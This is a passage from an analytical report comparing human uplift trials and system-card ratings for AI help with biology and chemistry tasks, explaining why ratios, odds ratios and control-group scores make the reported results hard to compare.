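OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. Astra is rated High for biology and chemistry, which Notebookcheck says means it cannot yet create a new threat entirely on its own. But OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers help to experts, so the lower rating implies that OpenAI judged Astra's uplift to experts as well as what it can do alone.

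SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's earlier model gave "meaningful expert uplift on dual-use tasks", although people still had to make up for its limited judgement. This finding is consistent with a High rating, because meaningful help to an expert may fall well short of enabling a new weapon. Measuring the uplift would require scores from similar experts working without the model.

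Google DeepMind's framework, which refers to a "medium resourced" actor, also measures uplift relative to a baseline. Gupta and colleagues' list of human trials from 2023 to 2026 includes studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon but none by Google.

### Why 2.53 and 4.16 cannot be compared

It is tempting to rank these trials by their ratios and conclude that the models in Zhang and colleagues' study, at 4.16, helped more than Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's, at 2.53. The ratios don't support this. One problem is the weakness of ratios noted earlier, that the size of the change depends on the control group's score. For a ratio of 2.53, the range is wide:

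| Control score out of 100 | Score at 2.53 times that level | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.1 | 6.1 points |
| 10 | 25.3 | 15.3 points |
| 25 | 63.3 | 38.3 points |
| 39 | 98.7 | 59.7 points |

People in the first row still fail at almost everything, while those in the last have nearly mastered the task. The control group's score also limits the ratio. If the control group averages 50 out of 100, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if everyone with the model gets full marks. An easier test can therefore make a model look less helpful by ratio even when the model raises scores by more points.

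This happens within Zhang and colleagues' own results:

| Task set | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| A coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |

The virology test has the largest ratio but the smallest difference. AI raised the success rate on the coding task by nearly three times as many percentage points as on the virology test, but someone comparing ratios would conclude that it helped most with virology.

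The figure of 4.16 is also a different kind of ratio. Its interval is for an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues estimate that novices were right about 5% of the time without AI, which gives odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a success rate of about 18%, so novices with AI were about 3.6 times as accurate. The gap between the two ratios grows as the control score rises. With a control score of 50%, the same odds ratio would mean a score of 81% with AI, which is only 1.6 times as accurate.

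The laboratory trial reports ratios of success rates rather than odds ratios, which makes its results look even smaller beside 4.16. On the component task where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, the ratio of success rates is 1.25 but the odds ratio is about 1.8. Converting the results to the same measure removes some, but not most, of the apparent disagreement between the trials.

A small control group also makes the ratio uncertain, because the group's average is the denominator. Suppose ten control participants average 25, with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% interval for their true average runs from about 11 to 39. Even if the assisted group's score of 63 were exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.9. Gupta and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's 2025 trial gives neither the control score nor an interval, so readers can't tell from the ratio of 2.53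 alone how many points the model added or how certain the gain was.

The choice of task can also inflate a ratio. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few people, or none, can complete without AI, because uplift is hard to detect when most of the control group succeeds. They suggest creating such a task if necessary by limiting time, leaving out supplies or mislabelling samples. This makes a study more sensitive, but it also pushes the control score, the ratio's denominator, towards zero. If the model happens to be good at diagnosing the added obstacle, the evaluator will measure a large uplift that may not exist in a normal laboratory.

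Nearly identical ratios can mean different things. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives average scores on the biologists' protocol task of 0.27 for a control group and 0.68 for the model working alone. The ratio is 2.52, almost the same as the 2.53 from Anthropic's 2025 trial. But the 2025 ratio compares novices with and without a model, while the 2.52 compares a model with biologists, so it doesn't measure uplift.

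### Where the disagreements come from

The clearest disagreement is between Zhang and colleagues and the laboratory trial, probably mostly because their tasks differed. The models were of the same generation and both control groups had the internet without AI, so neither the models nor the baselines can explain much of the disagreement. A model's answer can fully solve a written question, but people in a laboratory still have to find the right materials, handle them correctly and notice when something has gone wrong.

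The participants also differed, which makes this less certain. Half of those in the laboratory trial came from the biological sciences but counted as novices because they had little practical experience. Those who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions came from subjects such as English and philosophy. If biology students can find more online on their own, the laboratory trial would have measured less uplift even if both studies had used the same task.

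Newer models plausibly explain why the 2024 RAND and OpenAI trials found little uplift and Anthropic's 2025 trial found much more. All three trials involved planning or written work, and results within Anthropic's trial varied considerably by model. However, RAND tested teams and half of OpenAI's participants were experts, so the baselines differed as well as the models.

Gupta and colleagues later found no material uplift in biology with a more recent model, which progress in AI cannot easily explain. Amazon's model may have been less helpful than Opus 4, but the two results may also be compatible, depending on how Anthropic's control group scored. If that group scored 4 out of 100, Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 would mean a gain of about 6 points, which is below Gupta and colleagues' 10-point threshold. If it scored 25, the gain would be about 38 points, far above the threshold, and the results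 would conflict. Gupta and colleagues also required participants to have some biology education, which may have raised their control group's scores.

One result in Zhang and colleagues' study suggests that the measured benefit of AI depends on what the control group has to work with. On a long virology task, novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it, the only set on which AI brought no benefit. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, and they think this removed the advantage of using AI to find it. Other problems weaken this evidence. The models did not receive the paper and sometimes refused to answer, and participants were accidentally missing part of the instructions.

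Researchers could separate these explanations at fairly low cost by having the participants in a laboratory study also spend a day answering written questions, with or without AI as in their main task. If AI raised their scores on the questions as much as it did for Zhang and colleagues' novices, but still made little difference in the laboratory, the task would explain the different results. If it raised their scores much less, the explanation would be the participants or how they used the models.
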